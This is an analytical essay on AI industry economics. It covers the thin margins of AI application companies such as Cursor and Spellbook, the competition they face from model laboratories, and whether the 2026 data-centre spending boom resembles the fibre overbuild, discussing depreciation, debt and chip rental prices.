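Established software companies keep most of what their customers pay, because one more user costs them very little. In their annual accounts for 2025, Salesforce reported a gross margin of about 77% and Adobe about 89%. A company selling an AI application, however, has to pay for tokens every time someone uses it.

Anthropic's prices show how little a company can earn by reselling tokens. Its self-service plan for larger organisations starts at $20 a month per user, plus tokens at list price, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. If an employee uses $200 of tokens a month, the employer pays $220. A company selling an independent tool has to match that price while paying Anthropic the same $200 for tokens, which leaves it $20 before its other costs.

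| Where the tool gets its tokens | Cost of tokens | Left from $220 | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from Anthropic at list price | $200 | $20 | 9% |
| Half from a model at a tenth of the price | $110 | $110 | 50% |
| All from a model at a tenth of the price | $20 | $200 | 91% |
| Anthropic's own tool | $70 | $150 | 68% |

The last row assumes that Anthropic earns a 65% gross margin on tokens, the bottom of the range that analysts estimated from its prospectus. Anthropic's advantage over the independent tool is smaller when its servers are full, because it could have sold the same tokens to another customer at list price. Large application companies may also negotiate discounts.

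The two middle rows show why application companies are so keen on cheap models. To match Salesforce's 77%, the tool would have to send about 83% of its tokens to the cheaper model. That model would also have to do the work equally well without using more tokens. And the customer would have to keep paying $220, which is unlikely if a competing tool makes the same saving and cuts its price.

### Cursor's revenue and margin

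Cursor is a program for writing code with AI. Its maker, Anysphere, built it by modifying Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, and let users choose among models from several companies. Asplund, in *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*, calls Anysphere the fastest-growing company ever to sell subscription software to businesses.

| Date | Cursor's annualised revenue | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $100 million | Asplund |
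| April 2025 | $200 million | Asplund |
| End of 2025 | $1.2 billion | Asplund |
| April 2026 | $2 billion | Granda |
| June 2026 | $4 billion | ABI Research |

The April 2026 figure comes from *SpaceX x Cursor*, a PitchBook note (Granda, 2026). ABI Research describes the June figure as "reportedly" $4 billion. Revenue overstates how well a business like this is doing, because much of it goes to model companies. If customers use twice as many tokens and Cursor passes on the cost, its revenue can nearly double without any new customers or extra profit.

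Cursor was a private company, so estimates of its margins come from press and analysts' reports, which differ on whether it made a gross profit. In April, The Next Web (2026) reported that Cursor had reached a slightly positive gross margin by using its own Composer model and cheaper outside models. After the June sale, Asplund put the margin at about −20%. At $4 billion of revenue, that would be a gross loss of $800 million a year, before Cursor paid its engineers or sales staff. Asplund may have used figures from an earlier period or counted the cost of free users differently. But both estimates are at least about 75 percentage points below Salesforce's margin.

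The average also covers customers with very different margins. Sacra's profile of Cursor reports that large companies were profitable in April, while individual developers cost more than they paid. Businesses brought in about 60% of revenue, according to The Next Web. If Cursor earned a 20% gross margin on them, a gross margin of -30% on everyone else would have cancelled the profit.

Cursor's price plans help explain its losses on individual customers. The Pro plan costs $20 a month, and the Ultra plan costs $200 but includes 20 times as much use. If a Pro customer who uses the full allowance costs Cursor $15, the full Ultra allowance costs it $300, and Cursor loses money on every Ultra customer who uses more than two thirds of it. Most people who choose a $200 plan expect to use it heavily, a problem mobile operators also had with unlimited data.

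### What happened when Cursor raised its prices

In 2025 Cursor moved most customers to usage-based billing, which should stop heavy users from costing more than they pay. Businesses saw the effect when they renewed their contracts in 2026. *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond* (Constantin, 2026) describes a consulting firm that had paid about $200,000 a year for 800 licences, or roughly $21 a month each. Cursor asked for about $1.5 million for the same use, and the firm negotiated the price down to $250,000.

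If the first offer was close to what that use would cost Cursor, the final price covered about a sixth of the cost. Cursor may instead have started high and expected to negotiate. Either way, it asked for more than seven times the old price and got an increase of only 25%. That is a poor result for a company whose supposed advantage is its relationship with the customer. The drug company Sanofi and the security company Druva faced renewal prices about five times those of the year before. Sanofi's chief digital officer, Emmanuel Frenehard, said "I may not renew with Cursor" and that Claude Code offered a better deal.

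These customers were willing to spend far more on AI, but not with Cursor. The consulting firm expected to pay Anthropic at least $10 million in 2026, up from almost nothing in 2025 and 40 times what it had agreed to pay Cursor. We can't tell from one firm's bill how the whole market divides its spending, but this one contradicts the idea that money moves from the model to the application.

Claude Code may not stay the better deal. Bratton reports in *Anthropic's Claude Code Reigns Despite Rising Interest in Codex, Open-Source Models* that Anthropic has also moved towards charging by use and that its customers' costs have surged in recent months, though Claude Code's lead has so far been hard to overcome. A company that sells both the tool and the model still bears the cost of heavy users, but its margin on the tokens gives it more room to absorb that cost.

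### When the supplier sells the same product

Anthropic was one of Cursor's main suppliers when it launched Claude Code in February 2025. Cursor was built around an editor in which a programmer wrote code with a model's help. Claude Code took a whole task, edited the files and ran the tests itself. Asplund reports that Claude Code's revenue passed Cursor's late in 2025 and reached $2.5 billion a year by February 2026. OpenAI's competing product, Codex, had reached $1 billion in January. Cursor's management declared a state of emergency and made training its own model a priority.

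According to Bratton, companies moved to Claude Code in large numbers around the turn of the year, and both GitHub Copilot and Cursor lost ground. Copilot had pioneered AI code completion in 2021 and belongs to Microsoft, whose sales network is about as strong as any software company's. The episode suggests that customers will leave an established application for a better way of working, just as they leave a model for a better one.

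Cursor lost share in a market that was growing extremely fast, so its revenue still more than tripled in the first half of 2026. When a supplier enters an application company's market, the company can lose its power over prices long before its sales fall.

Coding tools are only part of what the laboratories sell directly. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by August 2026, according to Sacra, which makes OpenAI one of the largest application companies in the world. Anthropic also rents out application infrastructure. Its Managed Agents service runs an agent's loop of steps for the customer and charges $0.08 per hour of activity plus tokens, so an agent working around the clock would add $1.92 a day to the token bill. At that price, an independent company can't build much of a business on running the loop alone.

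Mobile operators' failed attempts to sell content and messaging are a poor guide to how well the laboratories will do at selling applications. Claude Code isn't limited to one network's subscribers. Anthropic can also train a model and a coding tool to work together, whereas operators' content gained nothing special from the network that carried it. Claude Code overtook a strong independent company within a year, and none of the operators' messaging services did that to WhatsApp.

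The telecoms comparison holds in one respect, because a laboratory's tool normally ties customers to its own models, as an operator's service tied customers to that operator. Customers who want to switch whenever another laboratory takes the lead therefore still have a reason to buy from an independent company. Messer warns that laboratories will try to weaken that reason by copying Oracle. The database language SQL was a public standard, but Oracle encouraged customers to write their business rules in its own extension, PL/SQL, so customers who wanted to leave years later had to rewrite them. A company that builds hundreds of agents inside one laboratory's tools could end up in the same position.

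### Composer and the sale to SpaceX

Cursor responded by buying fewer tokens. In November 2025 it launched Composer, a coding model trained on data from its own users. Composer 2.5 is built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot, according to Sacra, so Cursor didn't have to pay for all of its training. It could concentrate on the part where it had an advantage, because it had records of how developers accept, reject and correct a model's suggestions.

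The saving is clearest in India, where Cursor launched a plan in July 2026 for ₹649 (about $7) a month, roughly a third of the price of Pro. The plan runs on Composer and Grok 4.5 and leaves out the frontier models from OpenAI and Anthropic (Popa, 2026, *Cursor's $7 India plan runs on its own AI models*). Cursor's regional head, Simon Green, said the plan was sustainable at that price. An application company can therefore avoid an expensive supplier for work that cheaper models do well enough. But when customers want the frontier models, both they and Cursor still have to pay for them.

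Training also brings back the fixed costs that application companies were supposed to avoid. Cursor needed far more computing power to compete with Anthropic and OpenAI, and SpaceX had it after buying Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February. Under an agreement announced in April, SpaceX could either buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay $10 billion for their joint work. Soni and Sophia reported on 16 June, in *SpaceX locks in $60 billion Cursor deal to close gap with rivals*, that SpaceX had chosen to buy Cursor and would pay entirely in shares. The purchase was complete by 14 August, when Cursor (2026) told customers to expect more capable models at lower cost.

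The $60 billion price is the best evidence for the application layer. Investors had valued Cursor at $29.3 billion in November 2025, so its owners doubled their money in about seven months, at least on paper. WhatsApp's founders also got rich selling a product that earned little. In both cases the buyer paid for users and for what it hoped to do with them. Granda argues that SpaceX wanted Cursor's data, customers and model to help xAI catch up with its rivals. If that is right, a company in the model layer bought Cursor because it thought it couldn't win on models alone.

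SpaceX's purchase may also weaken Cursor. Granda thinks Cursor's strongest protection from competitors is that users can choose freely between models, and expects SpaceX to push them towards Grok. But SpaceX has some reason to be careful. Anthropic both supplies Cursor and competes with it, and Asplund reports that Anthropic also rents computing power from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, so none of the three companies can easily cut off another without hurting itself.

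### Spellbook and the market for legal software

Spellbook, a much smaller company than Cursor, sells software that helps lawyers draft and review contracts. Anthropic then entered the same market with Claude for Legal, and Spellbook moved much of its model spending to OpenAI, according to a November 2026 Forbes report that Sacra cites.

The switch shows that application companies can punish a supplier that competes with them. Anthropic lost revenue from Spellbook, and it would have struggled to raise the prices it charged Spellbook while OpenAI sold a good alternative. Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $8 billion, so any of them that sells applications could do it far more harm by switching than Spellbook did.

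But changing supplier didn't remove Claude for Legal from the market, and OpenAI also competes with some of the companies it supplies. In September it released Astra for Law, a version of its flagship model set up for legal work. OpenAI offers it directly to law firms and to legal software companies such as Harvey and Legora, which sell to law firms themselves (*Introducing Astra for Law*, 2026). A month later Microsoft added more than 20 legal skills, including contract review, to its Copilot assistant. *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal* (Ambrogi, 2026) counts Microsoft as the fourth AI giant in five months to build a set of legal tools.

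Spellbook has tried to take on more of its customers' work. In June it launched a product for writing and renewing contracts, which its chief executive called "bigger" than its original assistant (McLauchlan, 2026, *Spellbook aims to write and renew the world's contracts with AI*). This could help Spellbook keep its customers. A lawyer can paste a contract into any chatbot for review, but a company that tracks all its agreements in one system has much more to move if it leaves.

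Other legal software companies are selling through the laboratories' products. OpenAI announced 26 new plugins that connect ChatGPT to legal software, but named only four of the companies behind them: Harvey, iManage, Legora and Thomson Reuters (Ambrogi, 2026, *Yesterday Came OpenAI's Launch Into Legal*). A plugin can bring in customers cheaply, but lawyers may start work in ChatGPT and see the specialist product as only one of several tools behind it. OpenAI could then charge software companies for access to customers, as Apple does in its App Store.

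### Why software shares fell in early 2026

Investors were worried about applications well before most of these launches. In early February 2026, shares in software and data companies, including the legal research provider Thomson Reuters, fell sharply after Anthropic released add-ons that let Claude do legal and other office work. The fall counts against the view that profit will move up to applications, because these companies already had the customers, data and workflows that were supposed to protect them.

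Share prices, however, reflect what investors expect, and small changes in expectations can move them a long way. Suppose investors want a return of 10% a year from a software company whose profit they expect to grow 5% a year for ever. The company is worth 20 times next year's profit, since 1/(0.10 − 0.05) = 20. If they lower their growth forecast to 3%, it is worth about 14 times, or 29% less, although its current profit hasn't changed. Share prices can therefore fall long before margins do, or even if margins never fall.

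The competition investors feared has since arrived, at least in law. By June, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders* (2026) was describing Anthropic's tools for particular industries as a threat to companies that build on its models. But Thomson Reuters is also one of the companies with a ChatGPT plugin, because a model that drafts a legal argument still needs reliable cases to cite. The companies most at risk are probably those whose product is mainly a set of instructions and a convenient interface for someone else's model.

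### Are applications easier to copy than models?

Cheap models lower an application company's costs, but they also lower all its competitors' costs, and AI that writes code makes it cheaper to build a competing product. The barrier to entry was low for Cursor, which began as a copy of an existing editor. Another company, Windsurf, soon followed with a similar product and reached $82 million of annualised revenue by July 2025. That month Google hired Windsurf's team, and Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, bought the rest of the company.

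Free competitors also limit prices. Constantin reports that some companies are replacing both Cursor and Claude Code with open-source harnesses and have cut their bills by as much as 97%. Constantin sees this as a sign that value is moving from the model to the software around it, and calls that software the most expensive part of AI coding.

Cursor's margin makes that reading hard to accept. If a tool's gross margin is around zero, almost everything customers pay covers the cost of serving them, so replacing the tool with a free one saves very little. Even on the highest estimate of Anthropic's margin, removing all of it would not cut a bill by 97%. Savings that large have to come mainly from using fewer tokens or much cheaper models. The harness makes those savings possible, but its makers give it away, so most of the benefit goes to the customer.

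The Indian plan supports the same conclusion. Cursor found a cheaper way to serve its customers and charged them about 65% less, though in theory it could have kept the old price and earned a software company's margin. It was partly trying to win users in India, where its user base had tripled in a year to more than three million developers. Companies usually cut prices to win users when they expect to lose them to another company otherwise.

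Application companies have better prospects when competitors can copy their software but not what has built up around it, such as a customer's past agreements in a contract tool or millions of developers' corrections in a coding tool. It is still unclear how much customers will pay for these advantages. The best evidence comes from coding, where Cursor had the users, the data and a choice of models but still couldn't get a consulting firm to pay more than about $26 a month per licence.

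## Is the data-centre boom an overbuild like the fibre boom, and who profits from it?

Chip makers earn far more from AI than the companies that build applications or train models. Nvidia reported a net profit of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026. That profit was nearly four times Anthropic's latest quarterly revenue. About half of Nvidia's sales are to a few very large technology companies, most of which now spend more cash than their businesses bring in.

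Computing power is still scarce, so there is no glut like the one that ruined the fibre carriers. But the builders are ordering capacity years ahead, with more and more borrowed money, and a glut could still follow.

### Who is being paid, and by whom

Nvidia spends about $25 of every $100 in revenue on making its products and $8 on research, sales and administration, which leaves $67 in operating profit. Data-centre sales make up 93% of its revenue. The largest cloud and internet companies accounted for $60.1 billion of these sales in the latest quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Specialist AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses spent $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier.

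Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, are also profitable. Google Cloud's revenue doubled to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, with a profit margin of 36.2% (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). That is a profit of about $11 billion, although some of it comes from ordinary cloud services and sales of Google's own AI chips.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, made a profit of $26.2 billion in the third quarter, but its free cash flow, the cash a business generates minus its capital spending, was minus $9.1 billion. It generated $42.3 billion and spent $51.4 billion on buildings and equipment, as Rijo reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026). Profit was higher because accountants spread the cost of a server over the years it is expected to last. Alphabet deducted only $8.4 billion of such costs,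 called depreciation, when calculating the quarter's profit.

The four largest spenders have all raised their plans since January, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*.

| Company | Planned 2026 capital spending, as of January | As of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
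| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027. Their combined free cash flow over the past twelve months was $62 billion, down 70% from a year earlier, and in the latest quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Ehsan (2026) says in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* that the five biggest technology companies can no longer cover their spending from operations. That was true of Amazon, Alphabet and Meta in the latest quarter, but the four together still covered their spending over the past twelve months.

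Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have also signed contracts committing them to spend more than $3 trillion in the coming years, by a Bloomberg count described in Stanciuc's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). Future leases, some for 30 years, make up $1.3 trillion, and other orders $1.9 trillion. The total includes things unrelated to data centres, such as films and programmes for Amazon. It also leaves out existing leases and debt, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home (2026).

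### The two booms compared

| | Fibre | AI data centres | If demand disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Traffic doubled yearly; many builders planned for far more | Computing power is scarce | A glut would start from a shortage, so it would take longer to appear |
| Cost of extra capacity | Low once the trench was open | High, because it takes more chips | Companies can cut most of their future spending |
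| Life of the asset | Up to 25 years | Five or six years for servers, in company accounts | The glut clears sooner but leaves less behind |
| Funding | Mostly debt, at companies with little cash flow | Cash from other businesses, with fast-growing debt and leases | The largest builders survive; some lenders and small companies may not |
| Yearly spending | About 1.1% of US GDP | About 2.3% | Suppliers have more to lose |
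| Supplier finance | Loans from equipment makers | Mostly purchases of customers' shares | The supplier loses its investment and its orders together |

The shortage of computing power, the cost of adding more and the strength of the largest buyers weaken the comparison with fibre. The size of the spending, the short life of the chips and the suppliers' dependence on a few customers would make a bust worse.

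### How big is the boom?

The table's fibre figure uses Litan's estimate that telecoms companies invested $500 billion over five years, when American GDP averaged a little over $9 trillion. The AI figure compares $730 billion with a GDP of roughly $32 trillion. Both figures are approximate because Litan's total includes switches and wireless networks, and the $730 billion includes building abroad and Amazon's warehouses. Amazon's cloud business accounted for about two thirds of the company's third-quarter spending. Counting only that share of Amazon's spending for the whole year lowers the AI figure to about 2%.

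Alderson's *Are we really repeating the telecoms crash with AI datacenters?* reaches the opposite conclusion about size. He starts from $2 trillion of telecoms spending, which he puts at nearly $1 trillion a year in today's money. But the $2 trillion is a poor measure of investment, so Litan's figure is safer to use. Alderson also argued that AI spending was growing less dramatically than news stories suggested, citing plans by Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet to spend $255 billion in 2025, but their plans for 2026 add up to about $590 billion.

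### A shortage now and a possible glut later

The strongest argument against a repeat of the fibre bust is that customers are waiting for capacity. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in July that the company could not meet all the demand it expected in 2026, even at its current rate of construction, according to the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk (2026). Jassy has an interest in saying so, but other evidence supports his claim. Anthropic paid well above its usual rates for short-term computing in the third quarter. Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. Intel could not ship all the chips customers wanted because it was short of memory, packaging and other parts, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Capital Spending Outruns Cash Flow as Intel Faces Supply Limits* (2026).

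A popular argument that the data-centre boom differs from the fibre boom relies on a poor comparison. City AM's *Why the AI boom can’t be compared to the dotcom bubble* says that carriers used less than 3% of the fibre, while customers have committed to more than 90% of new data-centre capacity before construction starts. Both figures come from the investment firm Redpoint Ventures. The fibre figure seems to measure average traffic against capacity, while the data-centre figure measures signed contracts. A tenant can sign a contract and later find that it has too few customers of its own. The fibre carriers' sales to one another also looked like solid demand.

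Even a real shortage of capacity today is weak evidence that capacity will still be short in 2028. Alderson points out that a data centre takes two or three years to build, while chips take six to twelve months to arrive. A company planning three years ahead might need three or four times its present capacity if AI agents spread slowly, or 30 to 50 times if they spread quickly. Even a company that correctly expects demand to soar can overbuild. If it builds for 50-fold growth and demand grows 40-fold, it will have 25% more capacity than it needs.

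Companies have reason to build too much capacity rather than too little, because a shortage sends customers to a rival, while an excess may only mean a few bad years. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in 2024 that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting", according to *The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust*, an article published by DeepLearning.AI in late 2025. That may be right for Alphabet, but if all its rivals reason the same way, together they will build more than any forecast of demand can justify. The fibre company Global Crossing lost its money this way, even though its traffic forecast was correct.

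History gives some reason to expect an overbuild. *The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust* cites a study of 51 innovations from the 19th and 20th centuries, 37 of which led to investment bubbles.

How long a surplus lasts depends on how fast demand grows. If capacity exceeds demand by 25%, demand will catch up in about four months if it doubles every year, but will take more than two years if it grows 10% a year. This is why Alderson expects a mistake about timing to cause "2-3 years of financial pain" rather than permanent waste.

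### More computing takes more chips

Adding capacity costs AI companies more than it cost a fibre carrier that already had a trench open. To double its computing power, an AI company has to buy roughly twice as many chips and find the electricity to run them. About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, and 35% on data centres.

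This makes it harder to overbuild by accident and easier to stop building. A company that sees demand weaken can finish a building and leave part of it empty, without buying the servers that would have cost more than the building. It still has to pay for whatever it has already ordered.

Technology also improved much faster in fibre. Alderson says that a strand of fibre could carry 100,000 times more traffic after a decade. AI chips do about 40% more work per unit of electricity each year, which compounds to a 29-fold gain over ten years. New equipment also let existing fibre carry more traffic, which added to the glut, whereas better chips only make the chips a company already owns less competitive.

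Better software is the closer parallel, because it can increase the output of every server already in place. Meta told investors that it expects to make its Muse models more than ten times cheaper to run within a year. If it succeeds and use of Muse grows only fivefold, half of the servers that run Muse today will sit idle. OpenRouter's rapid growth suggests that cheaper models have so far attracted enough new use to fill the servers. Alderson still considers a leap in efficiency the greatest risk to the builders, and he is probably right, because it would affect all their servers at once, much faster than they could cancel orders.

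### How long does a server last?

Fibre companies wrote off their cables over as long as 25 years. In Culpium's *This AI Bubble is More Memory Than Dot-Com*, a $2.5 billion fibre network written off over 25 years reduces profit by $100 million a year, while servers that cost the same but are written off over five years reduce it by $500 million a year.

Companies have some freedom to choose the period, and most have lengthened it. Tunguz compared their policies in 2025.

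| Company | Assumed life of servers before 2020 | In 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 3 years | 5 years, down from 6 in 2024 |
| Microsoft | About 3 years | 6 years |
| Alphabet | About 3 years | 6 years |
| Meta | 3 years | 5.5 years |
| CoreWeave | – | 6 years, up from 4 before 2023 |
| Nebius | – | 4 years |

CoreWeave and Nebius are specialist cloud companies that rent out Nvidia chips. For the same purchase at the same price, CoreWeave reports a third less depreciation each year than Nebius.

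When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, chips failed at a rate of about 9% a year. If 9% of the remaining chips fail each year, three quarters will still work after three years and about half after seven. The figure therefore doesn't support critics' claim that AI chips last only one to three years in practice, though Tunguz cites it for that claim, along with a Google engineer's estimate. Chips do wear out faster under heavy use, but most owners will replace them before they fail because newer ones do the same work for less money.

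The dispute matters less to Alphabet than to its smaller competitors. Alphabet spent about $33 billion on servers and networking equipment in the third quarter. Spreading that expense over six years reduces profit by $5.6 billion a year. If the equipment lasted only three years, the reduction would be $11.1 billion a year. After four quarters of similar purchases, the difference would be about $22 billion a year, or 14% of Alphabet's operating profit at its present rate. Alphabet could absorb that, but a company with thin profits and no other business might not be able to.

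One advantage of chips' short lives is that a glut shrinks by itself. Suppose the world has 25% more capacity than it needs, demand stops growing and nobody adds capacity. If the assets are spread evenly across all ages, the surplus will wear out in one year for assets that last five years, and in five years for assets that last 25. After a boom, clearing a glut of chips would take somewhat longer because most of them would be nearly new.

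But idle time costs the owner of a chip much more than the owner of fibre. Two years without customers use up a third of a chip's six-year life, compared with 8% of fibre's 25 years. Alderson may be right that companies would eventually use their spare servers, but many of those servers would have lost much of their value by then. An overbuild of data centres would therefore leave less for later companies to use than the fibre boom did, apart from the buildings and their power connections. Alphabet expects its data centres to last between seven and 40 years, so they could be reused, as the empty fibre ducts were.

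### From spare cash to borrowed money

The fibre carrier Global Crossing and its competitors went bankrupt because their businesses didn't generate enough cash to service their debts, according to Culpium, which calculates that Global Crossing's capital spending was 1.3 times its operating expenses. But Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have profitable businesses in advertising, retail and software. Tunguz found that they generated $451 billion of cash from operations in 2024. That was a convincing answer to the telecoms comparison at the time, but their spending has since more than doubled.

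The answer became weaker in 2026. Alphabet's capital spending in the third quarter was 121% of the cash it generated. During the quarter it sold $28.7 billion of debt and $12.4 billion of new shares, and bought back no shares. In June it had announced an $84.8 billion share sale to pay for AI. Its long-term debt was nearly six times as large as a year earlier, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026).

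Meta still has more than $82 billion in cash and securities, but it is creating a new class of shares that would let it raise money without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control, according to Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*. Oracle was the first of the large companies to report negative free cash flow, and it doesn't expect its cash flow to be positive again until 2028. It plans to pay less at the start of each project by borrowing from suppliers and collecting money from customers in advance.

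These companies are still a long way from Global Crossing's position. If Alphabet halved its capital spending, it would have about $17 billion a quarter left over at its present rate of cash generation. Such a cut would be hard because Alphabet has already signed $924 billion of purchase commitments. That equals more than four years of capital spending at the 2026 rate, although it includes energy and other costs. Alphabet has another $152 billion of leases that haven't started and similar obligations, and leases, like loans, still have to be paid in a downturn.

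Some of the borrowing doesn't appear on the technology companies' balance sheets. According to Tunguz, a technology company and an investment firm set up a separate company, which borrows 70–90% of the cost of a data centre and rents the finished building to the technology company. Meta, for example, owns 20% of two data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that will cost about $41 billion, and will rent them from 2028 and 2029.

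Suppose such a company builds a data centre for $100 million, $80 million of it borrowed. The tenant then leaves, nobody else will pay the old rent, and the data centre's value falls to $70 million. The owners lose their whole $20 million and the lenders lose $10 million. The owners and lenders are safe as long as Meta keeps paying the rent. The risky data centres are those whose tenants depend on investors for money, or whose leases end before the lenders are repaid.

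A bust would therefore probably bankrupt fewer of the large builders than the fibre bust did, but lenders and property investors would bear some of the losses. Phillips concludes that the boom now depends on whether investors will keep funding it. Investors have become less enthusiastic. Meta's shares fell 7% the day after its October results, and Alphabet's fell more than 11% in after-hours trading, even though Google Cloud's revenue had just doubled.

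### Nvidia's investments in its customers

In September 2025 Nvidia announced it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in ten stages tied to data-centre construction. OpenAI's finance chief said most of the money would go back to Nvidia. Nvidia also had a $3 billion stake in CoreWeave, which had spent $7.5 billion on Nvidia's chips. *The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust* quotes the hedge fund manager Doug Kass, who said the industry was "buying its own revenue in circular fashion".

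Tunguz put Nvidia's investments and pledges at $110 billion, or 67% of its yearly revenue at the time. Lucent's commitments to lend to its customers had been 24% of its revenue. Nvidia has grown so much since Tunguz's estimate that $110 billion is now about 24% of its annualized revenue, based on the latest quarter.

The two companies' finances are very different, however. Lucent generated only $304 million of cash from its operations in its 2000 financial year. Nvidia could cover the loss of the entire $110 billion with less than two quarters' profit. It also mostly buys shares instead of lending, and most of its sales go to companies it doesn't finance.

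The greater danger for Nvidia is that its orders fall while it still has to pay its suppliers. Its commitments to them rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, when its cost of sales was about $29 billion. If the commitments are all for making its products, they cover more than three years' worth of supplies at that quarter's rate. Nvidia would use these up sooner if sales keep growing, as it expects. If customers cut back instead, it could end up with unsold stock, as Cisco and Nortel did in 2001.

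Nvidia is also becoming less dependent on the technology giants, two of which may have supplied 39% of its revenue in 2025. The group that includes specialist clouds and ordinary businesses now accounts for 44% of its data-centre sales, up from about 31% a year ago. But some of the newer customers are much less able than the giants to survive a bad year.

### What the rent on an old chip shows

The rental price of older chips is one of the few public signs of whether computing power is scarce. Each new generation does the same work more cheaply, so the rent on an old chip should fall gradually even in a healthy market. If the rent holds steady or rises, customers can't get as many new chips as they want, while a sudden fall suggests a glut.

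Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026. That price comes from an index of transactions at specialist clouds, reported in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price was $3.53. Transaction prices are the better guide because an owner can advertise a price that nobody pays. A wider gap between the two could be an early sign that owners were struggling to find customers.

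Customers are still paying $2.74 for a four-year-old design, which is hard to reconcile with a useful life of one to three years. One month's price isn't enough to tell which way the market is moving. Whether the owner profits at that price depends on what the chip cost, how the owner paid for it and how long it lasts.

Suppose a chip costs $40,000, including its share of the server and building. Customers rent it 80% of the time, and it costs $5,000 a year to run. The owner borrows the full price and repays it in equal yearly payments. Tunguz reports that loans secured by AI chips carried interest of about 14% in 2025, roughly three times the rate financially strong companies paid.

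| Interest rate | Years the chip lasts | Yearly repayment | Yearly profit or loss at $2.74 an hour | At $2.00 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 | $7,900 | $6,300 | $1,100 |
| 5% | 3 | $14,700 | −$500 | −$5,700 |
| 14% | 6 | $10,300 | $3,900 | −$1,300 |
| 14% | 3 | $17,200 | −$3,000 | −$8,200 |

If the chip lasts six years, both borrowers make money at $2.74. At $2.00, only the one that borrows cheaply does. Neither would switch the chip off, because any rent above about 71 cents covers the running costs. So in a glut, rents could fall a long way before owners switched any chips off. A 70% drop, like the one on long-distance fibre routes, would bring the H100's rent down to 82 cents, which is still above the running costs.

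### CoreWeave and the other specialist clouds

The borrower that pays 14% in this example is roughly like a specialist cloud company, or "neocloud". CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, had $10.45 billion of debt secured on its chips in 2025, and others had borrowed at least $10 billion more in the same way. Neoclouds are the companies most like the fibre carriers, because they borrow heavily to buy one kind of asset and have no advertising or software business to pay the interest.

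Lenders to these specialists have weaker security than it may appear. A bank that takes back an office building can wait for the market to recover, but chips lose value while the lender waits. A specialist is also most likely to default when chip rents are low, which is when its chips would sell for the least.

Specialist cloud companies have some protection while chips are scarce. CoreWeave and Nebius were among the first companies to receive Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems, alongside Google, Microsoft and Oracle. A long contract with a financially strong customer also guarantees the rent, whatever happens to the market price. That guarantee depends on the customer's ability to pay, however, and several of the largest users of computing power are model companies that still lose money.

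Culpium expects the AI industry to consolidate as the memory-chip industry did. About a dozen companies made memory chips in the early 2000s, and three now dominate the main type. Most of the dozen had an industrial group behind them, and many left the business when their parent companies and banks refused to cover any more losses. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft can cover losses at their own cloud businesses, but CoreWeave would need to persuade outside investors to cover its losses.

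If a specialist failed, its chips would probably stay in use. In the example above, the original owner needs about $2.18 an hour to cover its costs over six years at 14% interest. A buyer that paid $10,000 for the same chip and expected three more years of use would need only $1.33 an hour. It could undercut companies that paid full price, as the new owners of bankrupt fibre networks did.

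## How did cloud, chip and software companies keep their margins?

Some businesses that need very expensive equipment, or that compete with free products, have stayed highly profitable for years. People who reject the telecoms comparison think these businesses are better guides to AI. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out servers and software over the internet, kept 38.6% of its revenue as operating profit in the third quarter of 2026. A decade earlier, forecasters had expected renting servers to become a commodity business. Such cases are encouraging for model companies only if whatever protected those margins also exists in the model business.

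### The cloud price war of 2014

On 25 March 2014 Google cut its prices by 32% for rented servers, about 68% for most customers' data storage and 85% for its data analysis service. Amazon and Microsoft responded within days with large cuts of their own, according to TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft follow Google in price cuts*.

Google (2014) argued that cloud prices had been too high. Hardware costs had fallen 20–30% a year for five years, while cloud prices had fallen only 8%. This gap can raise a seller's margin even as prices drop. Suppose a cloud service sells for $100 and costs $80 to provide, half of it for hardware. If the price falls 8% a year, hardware costs fall 25% a year and other costs stay the same, then after five years the service sells for $66 and costs about $49.50. The customer pays a third less, and the seller's margin has risen from 20% to 25%.

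In January 2015, SiliconANGLE published a prediction that the largest companies would turn the cloud into "a battle of commodity economics" and drive out the smaller ones. Carlos Kirjner, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, expected the market to narrow to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to MacSurfer's *Infrastructure as a service*. Both predictions were largely right about the smaller companies.

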